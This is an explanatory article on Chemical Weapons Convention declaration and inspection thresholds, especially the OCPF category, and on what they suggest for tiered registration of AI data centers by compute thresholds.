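# Chemical Weapons Convention declaration thresholds as a model for tiered registration of AI data centers

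## What do chemical plants have to declare, and why compare them with data centers?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they have. It came into force in 1997, and 193 states, called States Parties, have joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, oversees the destruction of old weapons. It also monitors the civilian chemical industry, because many substances used in plastics, inks and medicines could also be used in weapons.

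A company reports to its government when its plant makes or uses more than a set amount of certain chemicals in a year. The government then sends a declaration to the OPCW, which inspects some of the declared sites. In recent years, several writers on AI policy have proposed borrowing parts of this system for data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models. How much they can usefully borrow depends on details of the chemical rules that are easy to get wrong, starting with what the Convention forbids.

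### A ban on purposes, with lists for checking

According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is developed, produced, stockpiled or used for a purpose that the treaty allows. The same rule applies to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals. The treaty allows uses in industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuels and lubricants. The type and amount of the chemical must also fit the stated purpose, so a laboratory cannot justify a large stockpile of nerve agent by claiming to do medical research.

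A chemical can therefore be a weapon without appearing on any list. Chlorine is the standard example. Industry uses it worldwide and the treaty's lists omit it, but attackers have used it as a weapon in recent times, as the OPCW notes in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. The drafters wanted the definition to be this broad. It covers novel agents and ones that nobody has yet invented, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which adds that most governments would probably look to the lists anyway.

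Those lists are called schedules. Inspectors cannot observe intent, so the Convention lists chemicals whose peaceful production and use deserve routine checking. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Turning an unlisted chemical into a weapon is still prohibited, and many listed chemicals have lawful uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that have a history as weapons or a high potential to become weapons, and that have little or no other use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. An example from the OPCW's visual guide, *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024),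 is thiodiglycol, which is used in water-based inks but can also be used to make sulfur mustard. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a choking agent used to make plastics, and triethanolamine, a nitrogen mustard precursor used in personal care products.

A fourth category, which has no list of chemicals, covers plant sites that make more than a threshold amount of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals. These sites are called "other chemical production facilities", or OCPFs. A discrete organic chemical is, broadly, any identifiable carbon compound, apart from a few exclusions such as carbon oxides. The treaty exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. It is stricter about PSF chemicals, the unscheduled organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and sulfur mustard contains sulfur.

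The schedules list chemicals that are of concern in themselves, but the Convention covers other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) for a different reason. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK government's guide for companies, explains that these plants matter because of their versatile production capabilities. Their equipment could make chemicals of concern, even if everything they do make is harmless.

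### Declared, eligible, inspected

A site can be on the OPCW's books without ever receiving an inspector, and the Convention separates the stages fairly carefully.

Each category of chemical has a declaration threshold, the yearly amount above which a government must report the site. Thresholds range from 100 grams for Schedule 1 chemicals to 200 tonnes for ordinary organic ones. Companies normally deal with the OPCW through their country's National Authority. Every State Party must set one up, and the OPCW describes it as the focal point for liaison with the organisation and with other members. In Britain this is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which draws its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. It collects the data, submits the declarations and escorts the inspectors.

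OCPF declarations require little detail. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they give the site's name, owner and address, its main activities, roughly how many relevant plants it has, and a broad range for total output, but they don't have to name individual chemicals. The UK government warns companies that inspectors will arrive knowing little or nothing about the site's manufacturing processes, and advises companies to prepare a good briefing.

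The inspection threshold, which OPCW papers also call the verification threshold, is the yearly amount above which the OPCW may routinely inspect a declared site. For some categories it is higher than the declaration threshold, so a site that makes a modest amount of one PSF chemical may have to report every year without being subject to routine inspection. According to the British government's summary, most but not all declared sites are eligible for inspection.

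Then comes inspection itself, which reaches only some of the eligible sites. For OCPFs the OPCW's staff select sites at random, with weights, and the treaty limits how many visits a country can receive in a year. The limit covers OCPF and Schedule 3 sites together:

maximum inspections per year = 3 + 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. The ceiling of 20 takes effect at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000, inspectors could visit no more than one site in fifty. This is a legal limit on intrusion, not a measure of the inspectorate's size, but in countries with a large chemical industry it still leaves most plants unvisited in any given year. The OPCW inspects the more dangerous categories of site much more often. In the UK, it has inspected Schedule 1 sites every two to three years on average and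 Schedule 2 sites every three to four, while the UK government considers it impossible to give a typical interval for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

Routine inspections of OCPFs are also fairly unintrusive. The government gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check that the site's activities match its declaration and, above all, that it is not producing Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW calls these inspections cooperative and distinguishes them from investigations.

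Routine inspections under the Convention cover only declared plants. The main tool for forcing access to undeclared ones is the challenge inspection, which a State Party that seriously suspects a violation can demand anywhere on another's territory, declared or not. The other state gets 12 hours' notice and may not refuse. Several governments have rehearsed challenge inspections, but according to the British guide, no State Party has ever initiated one.

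### Compute, and two places to put a threshold

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons regulators might prefer to monitor it over the other ingredients of AI. Advanced models need a great deal of compute. It is easier to detect than data or algorithms because it takes up physical space in data centers, and chips can't be copied like files. It can also be measured, and a few companies hold most of the compute that the most advanced models require.

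Two units measure it, and their names are confusingly alike. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out the distinction. FLOP, for floating-point operations, counts arithmetic operations and so measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s counts operations per second and measures the speed of a machine. The relation between them is the one between distance and speed:

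FLOP performed = FLOP/s × seconds of running time.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of one H100 as 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

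A regulator can base legal requirements on a model threshold or a facility threshold. A model threshold depends on the FLOP used to train a particular model. A facility threshold depends on the size or speed of a data center or computing cluster, whatever its owner does with it. A compute registry would be an official list of the sites above a facility threshold.

The two triggers cover different things. Al Ramiah and colleagues quote two thresholds from regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP for a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, about 100,000 H100s, would perform 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need nearly four months. (Both times assume that the chips run at full speed; at half speed they double.) The smaller cluster could therefore train a model above the model threshold, even though its speed is only a hundredth of the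 facility threshold. Conversely, the larger cluster would have to be registered even if it only ran finished models for customers.

### What the comparison claims

The proposal is to treat data centers as the Convention treats chemical plant sites. Owners would report a data center to a national body once it passed a certain size, and larger or more worrying sites would face more scrutiny. The case for this rests on a few similarities between data centers and chemical plants, some stronger than others.

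Both systems seem to deal with dual-use industrial capacity, which serves ordinary commerce but could also serve something dangerous, so neither can work by simply banning the equipment. Both also use quantity as a proxy for danger. An inspector can check tonnes and FLOP against records, but not intentions or future capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute thresholds a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. They prefer thresholds to tests of a model's dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, arguing that such tests miss failures nobody has thought of. In both fields, a proxy covers a lot of harmless activity and can miss a small operation with bad aims.

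The claim that sites far outnumber inspectors is less certain for AI. No international inspectorate for data centers exists, and the number of sites depends almost entirely on the threshold. If it covered only the clusters that can train the most advanced models, the concentration that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes would keep the list short, and inspectors might be able to visit every site. Scher and colleagues would set the threshold as low as 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. That list would be very long, and someone would have to choose which sites to visit, much as the OPCW does.

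Of the four chemical categories, OCPFs seem the closest match to large data centers. The schedules sort chemicals by identity, so sarin is listed in any quantity. AI chips can't be sorted this way, because the same hardware can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. A regulator would be interested in a large data center because of what it could do, which is nearly the same rationale as for OCPFs. The match is imperfect, because an OCPF is listed for what it produced in the previous calendar year. A plant that stands idle therefore drops off the list, while a facility threshold based on computing speed would keep an idle data center on the registry.

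A registry would also share the Convention's weakness in detecting undeclared activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centers. Declarations and routine visits help mostly with the first task.

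Nuclear safeguards are the more common model in writing on compute rules, but some researchers favor the Convention. Al Ramiah and colleagues make the fullest case for it, proposing mandatory declarations of data center infrastructure to a body like the OPCW and comparing control over compute with control over chemical precursors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) follows them and singles out the schedules and inspections as structural lessons. Others are interested mainly in the inspections. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, use the OPCW as one of five case studies for AI agreements, focusing on its powers and governance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the OPCW as a precedent for on-site and challenge inspections, and Scher and colleagues model the challenge inspections in their draft treaty on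 the Convention's.

The selection is slightly odd, because no government has used the challenge inspection that several of these authors admire, and the schedules, where the proposals mention them, depend on a kind of sorting that is not possible with chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the schedules without discussing OCPFs, and the OPCW case study by Wasil and colleagues covers neither. The OCPF category therefore remains largely unexamined, even though governments have spent more than two decades using it to register general-purpose industrial capacity by size and arguing over which sites should be inspected.

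## How do the thresholds change with the risk of the chemical?

Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex set the thresholds, with one part for each category of chemical. The highest declaration threshold is two million times the lowest. The table gives yearly amounts, and a threshold applies only to sites that exceed it.

| Category | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Activities that count | Years that count |
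|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g per facility for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals; any amount for protective work | None: every declared facility is inspectable | Production | Last year, next year |
| Schedule 2, part A, with asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing, consumption | Last three years, next year |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Production, processing, consumption | Last three years, next year |
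| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Production, processing, consumption | Last three years, next year |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes | Production | Last year, next year |
| OCPF, all discrete organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production by synthesis | Last year |
| OCPF, one PSF chemical at one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production by synthesis | Last year |

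### Schedule 1 has a ceiling too

For the most dangerous chemicals, listed in Schedule 1, the treaty limits quantities as well as requiring reports. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks and detectors.

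Production normally has to take place in a "single small-scale facility", one per country. The treaty limits each reaction vessel there to 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres to 500 litres. A government may also approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kg a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.

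A laboratory that makes less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals has no declaration or inspection duties under the treaty, though its own government may still regulate it. The British government licensed 11 organisations in 2025 to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for such purposes, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), but only one British organisation appeared in that year's Schedule 1 declarations. The exemption doesn't cover protective work, so a laboratory that makes nerve agent to test gas masks needs approval and a declaration however little it makes.

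Every declared Schedule 1 facility is subject to what the treaty calls systematic verification, which combines on-site inspections with monitoring instruments at the facility.

### Schedules 2 and 3

Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a government must declare a site that handles more than 100 kg of a part A chemical or one tonne of a part B chemical in a year. The one exception is BZ, a part A chemical that incapacitates people by causing delirium, which has a threshold of 1 kg. In all three cases, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold.

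Schedule 3 has a single pair of thresholds, 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection. The declaration threshold applies to each chemical separately. For inspection, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* refers to "200 tonnes aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical above the declaration threshold". The wording is awkward, but it most naturally means the combined total of all the chemicals that have passed 30 tonnes. On that reading, a site that makes 70 tonnes each of three Schedule 3 chemicals can be inspected, because its total is 210 tonnes. A site that makes 29 tonnes each of ten Schedule 3 chemicals doesn't have to be declared, although its total is 290 tonnes.

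### OCPFs: two ways onto the list

A site counts as an OCPF if, in the previous year, it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in total or one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, every site above the 200-tonne total can be inspected. A site listed only for its PSF chemicals can be inspected if one plant makes more than 200 tonnes of one of them.

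The separate inspection rule for PSF chemicals appears to be redundant. PSF chemicals are discrete organic chemicals, so a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of one already puts its site over the 200-tonne threshold for all discrete organic chemicals combined. The 30-tonne rule requires some smaller sites to declare, but the OPCW can't routinely inspect them as OCPFs.

### What else changes down the ladder

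The activities that count also depend on the schedule. For Schedule 2 chemicals, production (making a chemical by a reaction), processing (a physical step such as blending, which leaves the chemical intact) and consumption (turning it into a different chemical) all count. For Schedule 3 chemicals and OCPFs, only production counts. A factory that buys two tonnes of thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) to blend into ink is therefore declarable, while one that buys 500 tonnes of triethanolamine (Schedule 3) for cosmetics is not.

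The OPCW does get some information about trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, because governments report national totals for imports and exports, but these figures are not very reliable. The OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between States Parties in 2023 that were above the declaration threshold.

A site that stops using a Schedule 2 chemical must still be declared for up to three more years. For Schedules 2 and 3, governments must report planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins, or five days before the activity starts if it is planned later. Lists of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), which make ordinary organic chemicals, cover only the previous year and are due 90 days into the new one. A company that starts making these chemicals in January may therefore not appear on the list until the end of March the following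 year, about 15 months later. The delay can be longer because governments often file late. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 governments that submitted annual declarations of past activities met the deadline.

Declarations require less detail as the risk of the chemical falls. A Schedule 1 declaration includes an inventory of equipment, detailed diagrams, and the largest amount of each chemical in storage at any time during the year. For Schedule 2, governments give exact quantities, each plant's production capacity, the building it occupies, and whether the plant is dedicated to the chemical or multipurpose. They also report what the chemical is for and which countries it goes to. For Schedule 3, they give a range instead of an exact quantity. The lowest range is 30 to 200 tonnes, so the range alone shows whether a site with one such chemical can be inspected. OCPF declarations give only a broad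 range for total output and don't name the chemicals.

Inspections generally become less intensive as the risk of the chemical falls. The treaty sets no standard length for Schedule 1 inspections, and their number, duration and timing depend on the risk at each facility. Schedule 2 inspections may last up to 96 hours, with at least 48 hours' notice. Inspections of Schedule 3 facilities and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) may last up to 24 hours, with at least 120 hours' notice. According to the OPCW, an average inspection in 2024 took about 21 inspector days for Schedule 1, 18 for Schedule 2, 10 for Schedule 3 and 8 for OCPFs.

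Inspectors also have a narrower task at sites with lower-risk chemicals. At Schedule 2 sites, they check that production and use match the declared levels and that nobody has diverted the chemical, and the treaty gives them access to records for this. At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), they check the site against its declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals, but they see records only if the inspected country's government agrees that it would help. At OCPFs, the government may also manage their access to the production plants.

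The rules on facility agreements, which are written arrangements for inspections, follow the same pattern. Schedule 1 facilities must have one. Schedule 2 sites must have one unless the government and the OPCW agree to do without it. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs have one only if the government asks for it.

The OPCW takes samples less often than the Convention's text suggests. The text makes chemical analysis a standard part of Schedule 2 inspections and optional for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 42 Schedule 2 sites, but it took and analyzed samples in only six of its 200 industry inspections. At least one of those six was at a British producer of discrete organic chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

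### Mixtures and neighboring plants

A weight threshold is harder to apply when the chemical is one ingredient of a product. A hundred tonnes of ink with 5% thiodiglycol contains five tonnes of the chemical, which is five times the declaration threshold. Without an exemption, a company that blended the ink into something else would have to report as if it were handling the pure chemical.

The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical from declaration, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical create a risk. It left the percentages to the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's assembly of members. In 2000 the Conference exempted mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 part B chemical. It did not agree on a limit for part A chemicals until 2009. That limit is 1%, or 10% if the site's yearly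 amount stays below the inspection threshold. The rules for Schedule 1 and for OCPFs contain no comparable exemption.

A site's total production depends on what counts as a site. Part I of the Verification Annex defines a plant as a relatively self-contained area or building with production equipment. A plant site is one or more plants in the same place under one operational control, along with shared offices, laboratories and warehouses. If two unrelated companies operate on the same industrial estate, the thresholds would seem to apply to each company's plant site separately.

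Under British guidance, a site must declare a Schedule 3 chemical if its plants together expect to make more than 30 tonnes of it, even if each plant makes less than that. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives the example of a site where three plants expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes of one chemical. The total is 21 tonnes, so the company submits nothing. A company therefore can't avoid a declaration by splitting production between buildings, though it could still split production between sites.

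The threshold for PSF chemicals applies to each plant rather than to the whole site. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) defines a PSF plant as one that made more than 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical in the previous year. Two plants that each make 20 tonnes of the same chemical therefore fall below the threshold, although their 40 tonnes still count toward the site's 200-tonne total.

### One site under all four regimes

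Suppose that one company runs a plant site with a research laboratory and several plants, and that last year:

- the laboratory made 60 g of a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, for cancer research;
- an ink plant blended in 6 tonnes of purchased thiodiglycol, which is in Schedule 2 part B, down from 12 tonnes the year before;
- two plants made triethanolamine, which is in Schedule 3, 25 tonnes in one and 20 in the other, while a cosmetics plant used another 300 tonnes from an outside supplier;
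- another plant made 40 tonnes of an unscheduled flame retardant that contains phosphorus, and 120 tonnes of ester solvents.

The company expects to do the same next year.

The nitrogen mustard requires no declaration because the amount is under 100 g and the purpose is medical. If the laboratory wanted to make 120 g, the government would have to approve the work and send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before it began. In the United States, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles industry declarations, asks companies for 200 days' notice. The government would also need to reach a facility agreement with the OPCW before the laboratory started.

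The thiodiglycol is above one tonne, so the site is declarable under Schedule 2. Last year's 6 tonnes alone would not make it inspectable, but the 12 tonnes from the year before still count. The site remains open to Schedule 2 inspections this year and next, even if the ink plant never goes above 6 tonnes again.

The two triethanolamine plants together made 45 tonnes, which is enough for a Schedule 3 declaration but far from enough for an inspection. The 300 purchased tonnes don't count.

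The site produced 160 tonnes of unscheduled chemicals in total, below the 200-tonne threshold. The flame retardant passes the 30-tonne PSF threshold by itself, so the site goes on the OCPF list, but it isn't inspectable as an OCPF. An extra 50 tonnes of solvent would make it inspectable by bringing the total to 210 tonnes, although the solvent is probably the least worrying chemical on the site.

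Without the 12-tonne year, this site would report under three regimes and be inspectable under none.

### What the second threshold filters out

India's National Authority, in NACWC's *Thresholds*, describes inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. This is true only of Schedule 2. The ratio is less than seven for Schedule 3, and there's no gap at all for an OCPF above the 200-tonne total. The OPCW's figures for the end of 2024 show how many sites fall between the two thresholds:

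| Category | Inspection threshold ÷ declaration threshold | Declared sites | Inspectable sites | Share filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | no second threshold | 28 | 28 | 0% |
| Schedule 2 | 10 | 457 | 229 | 50% |
| Schedule 3 | 6.7 | 400 | 374 | 6.5% |
| OCPF | 1 (all organic chemicals) or 6.7 (one PSF chemical) | 4,617 | 4,441 | 3.8% |

The ratio between the first and second thresholds is fairly similar for Schedules 2 and 3, but the second threshold removes half the Schedule 2 sites and almost none of the Schedule 3 sites. Plant size probably explains the difference. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, and a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one usually makes more than 200. Schedule 2 covers many smaller operations, including companies that only use the chemicals. In 13 of the 37 countries with declared Schedule 2 sites, the second threshold leaves no site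 to inspect.

Going by the treaty text, the 176 OCPFs exempt from inspection should all be small PSF producers, because any site that qualified through its total output would automatically be open to inspection. The inspection threshold therefore removes very few sites from the OPCW's longest list, and its staff have to do nearly all the narrowing when they choose which sites to visit. A gap between thresholds saves inspectors work only if many sites fall inside it, so anyone designing tiers for data centers would need to know how facility sizes are distributed before deciding how far apart to set the thresholds.

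Applying the boundary correctly also depends on accurate declarations. Errors in government declarations led to three OCPF inspections in 2024 at sites that turned out not to be inspectable.

The declaration thresholds determine which sites the OPCW learns about individually, but a government can also collect information on sites below them. Britain has no minimum amount for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to the national authority. In 2025, 253 British organisations reported amounts too small for an individual declaration, which the government included in the national totals it sent to the OPCW. Only nine organisations submitted full Schedule 2 declarations, and none submitted one for Schedule 3.

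### Do the thresholds track risk?

The declaration thresholds generally rise as the chemicals become less dangerous. BZ has a lower threshold than the rest of its schedule, and PSF chemicals have a lower threshold than other organic chemicals.

But the schedules also reflect how much legitimate use a chemical has. The US government's first rules for industry, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), list toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility as the grounds for scheduling a chemical. A very dangerous chemical can therefore have a high threshold if industry makes enough of it.

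Phosgene is the clearest example of a threshold that doesn't match the danger. It caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, yet its declaration threshold is 30 tonnes, 30,000 times that of BZ, which is meant to incapacitate rather than kill. Its inspection threshold is 200 tonnes, the same as for ordinary solvents. Because of how amounts are added up, less dangerous chemicals can even face stricter rules. As calculated above, a site could make 290 tonnes of assorted Schedule 3 chemicals without a declaration if each stayed below 30 tonnes, while a site that made 21 tonnes each of ten harmless organic chemicals would have to declare them and could be inspected.

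Schedule 1 has the opposite problem, because one set of limits covers poisons of very different strength. The 100-gram threshold is the same for sulfur mustard as for saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin that is deadly in far smaller amounts. The members did write a special quantity for saxitoxin into the treaty, but it loosened a notification rule. Governments normally have to notify the OPCW 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, they now only have to do so by the time of the transfer.

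The burden on companies and governments shaped the system, but its effect on each number is harder to establish. The treaty's confidentiality rules, which the Bureau of Export Administration cites, limit the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. The Verification Annex contains no calculation that connects 30 or 200 tonnes to an amount of harm, and the round numbers look more like the result of negotiation than of calculation.

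High thresholds for common chemicals are still defensible. A site with a few kilograms of a nerve agent is unusual whatever its purpose, but thousands of factories could have a few kilograms of an industrial chemical, and listing them all would help inspectors very little. A threshold has to separate sites worth a closer look from the rest, so it should depend on how much is normal in the industry as well as how much would be dangerous. High thresholds work best against a state that needs tonnes of material for a large arsenal. They offer much less protection against a small group, for whom 29 tonnes of phosgene would be far more than enough.

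## Why are plants that make no listed chemical included, and how many turned out to matter?

At the end of 2024, 4,617 of the 5,502 industrial sites declared to the OPCW (84%) were "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). These plants are declared because they make ordinary organic chemicals such as solvents, fertilizers or dyes. The negotiators included them because of what their equipment could make, but the rule they adopted doesn't measure that capability.

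### Why negotiators looked beyond the schedules

A chemical weapons program can use much of the same equipment as an ordinary chemical company. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which need a large, specialized and costly industry. By the late 1980s, many countries had gained the means to make nerve agents by building modern chemical industries over the previous 20 years, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), an online copy of a guide that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, prepared during the negotiations. Various governments and intelligence services alleged that 10 to 20 countries besides the United States and the Soviet Union had chemical weapons. Most of these allegations remained unverified because no international body had procedures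 for checking them.

Some plants are much easier to convert than others. Commodity chemicals usually come from continuous plants, where raw materials flow in and a single product flows out, often for years. Specialty chemicals usually come from batch plants, where workers load a reactor, run the reaction, empty it and can then start on a different product. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 2,000 sites in the United States that did some batch processing, including small manufacturers that made chemicals to order and often changed what they made. Inspectors relying only on a list of dangerous chemicals would have no reason to visit such a plant until it had already made one of them.

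Some of the pressure for wider coverage came from chemical companies. The draft rules concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the main US trade association and its foreign counterparts proposed opening every plant that could make chemical weapons or their precursors to random inspection. Any one plant would face a small chance of a visit, and the burden would fall more evenly across countries. A government would also find it riskier to use an ordinary plant for illegal production. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their trade secrets.

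Governments accepted only part of the proposal. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US government favored it at first, then realized it could expose sensitive military sites to routine international inspection. US negotiators narrowed the definition to keep those sites out. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition because they feared the effect of inspections on their young chemical industries.

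The final treaty decides whether a plant must be declared by the amount of organic chemicals its site produced in the previous year, not by whether the plant could make a weapon. This rule is much easier to apply, since a company can read its output from its production records, while judging capability would require an engineer to assess every site. But output is a poor measure of how easily a plant can switch products. A methanol plant that made half a million tonnes last year must be declared even though it can make little else, while a batch plant that can switch products within days is exempt if its site made only 150 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals.

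### Inspections began in 2000

Governments had to submit their first OCPF lists within 30 days of joining the Convention, but inspections could not begin until the start of the fourth year after the treaty came into force. The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site required the OPCW's Director-General to report to members in the third year on experience with Schedule 2 and 3 sites and with the new OCPF lists. Members could then have changed the start date, but they kept it, and inspections began in 2000, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a presentation by two OPCW officials, Gulay and Forman (2015).

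The Convention required initial inspections of sites with scheduled chemicals, and OCPFs received a growing share of visits only as inspectors completed these. In Britain, for example, 132 organisations submitted declarations for organic chemicals in 1997, but the first inspection of such a site came in 2003. By the end of 2025 the country had received 93 of these inspections, more than all its Schedule 1, 2 and 3 inspections since 1997 combined, according to figures from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

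Progress through the worldwide list was slow too. The OPCW (2012) announced in March of that year that its inspectors had visited their 1,000th OCPF, an industrial plant in France. It justified the visits by saying that the layout and complexity of these plants could allow their owners to convert them to weapons work. Members had already agreed to raise the number of industry inspections from 209 in 2011 to 241 in 2014, with all the extra visits going to OCPFs.

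### What the definition catches, and what it misses

The treaty leaves out sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, the compounds of carbon and hydrogen that make up most of an oil refinery's output. In May 1997 the members also excluded polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, and oligomers, their shorter relatives. These exclusions remove a lot of bulk production, but a refinery that also makes MTBE, a fuel additive that contains oxygen, no longer makes only hydrocarbons and can end up on the OCPF list.

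*Verification* (2015), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, is the most thorough expert review of the category. It found that OCPFs vary greatly in their relevance to the Convention. Plants that make insecticides or herbicides are among the most relevant, because their owners could readily convert them to make scheduled chemicals. Plants that make methanol or the fertilizer urea offer little scope for conversion. The definition also covers formaldehyde plants, soap factories and some food and drink production, and it can include sites that make starch, perfume or glue.

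The PSF rule is a rough attempt to pick out the more worrying plants. A factory that already works with phosphorus or fluorine, both of which sarin contains, may have some of the skills and corrosion-resistant equipment needed for a weapons program. The treaty sets a lower declaration threshold for PSF plants and requires inspectors to concentrate on them during a visit. It also allowed members to decide how to divide inspection resources between PSF plants and the rest.

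As a marker of danger, though, PSF chemistry produces both false positives and false negatives. Many refrigerants contain fluorine and many detergents contain sulfur, while BZ and the nitrogen mustards, which are in Schedule 1, contain none of the three elements. Because the marker describes the product, it also can't distinguish a flexible batch plant from a large continuous one that makes a single fluorine compound. It is probably a better guide than tonnage alone, but a plant's equipment would be a more direct one.

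The definition also misses some plants that the OPCW's advisers consider highly relevant. A growing number of factories make organic chemicals in small volumes, including very potent drugs such as the opioid etorphine and toxins for treating cancer. Because these drugs work in minute doses, a factory has no reason to make 200 tonnes of one and may never appear on the OCPF list, even if it has the containment equipment and expertise to handle highly toxic substances.

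A size threshold would probably work better for data centers than for chemical plants. A larger computing cluster can train a larger model in the same time, so size is directly related to capability. The largest chemical plants are often the least adaptable, and a tonnage threshold tends to select them.

Differences in national practice also distort the count. The working group found that some governments had told companies not to declare certain mixtures, or chemicals made by biological processes, while others required declarations for both. The group saw no technical reason to exclude mixtures. Chemical reactions almost always produce a mixture, and a plant that sells a purer product usually differs only in having a purification step. Because governments declared the 4,617 OCPFs under somewhat different rules, two countries with identical industries could report different numbers.

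### What a declaration says

An OCPF declaration gives the OPCW very little to go on. Apart from the name, owner and location of the site, the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015) lists only six pieces of technical data for inspectors to compare with what they find:

- the main activities, as codes for broad groups of products;
- total output of organic chemicals, as a range;
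- the approximate number of plants that make them;
- the number of PSF plants;
- whether the site made more than 200 tonnes of any one PSF chemical;
- how many PSF plants fall into each of four output ranges.

The treaty sets three wide ranges for total output, with boundaries at 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. A site that makes 11,000 tonnes of several pesticide ingredients falls into the same range as a site that makes 900,000 tonnes of urea. If each has a single plant, the product codes and the PSF entries may be the only technical clues that the two sites have little in common.

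The form doesn't record flexibility, the property that justified the category. It has no entry for whether a plant works in batches or continuously, or whether it is dedicated to one product. Governments do report whether Schedule 2 plants are dedicated, so the OPCW has that information for a few hundred sites whose chemicals alone would attract attention, but not for the thousands of sites where it would be most useful.

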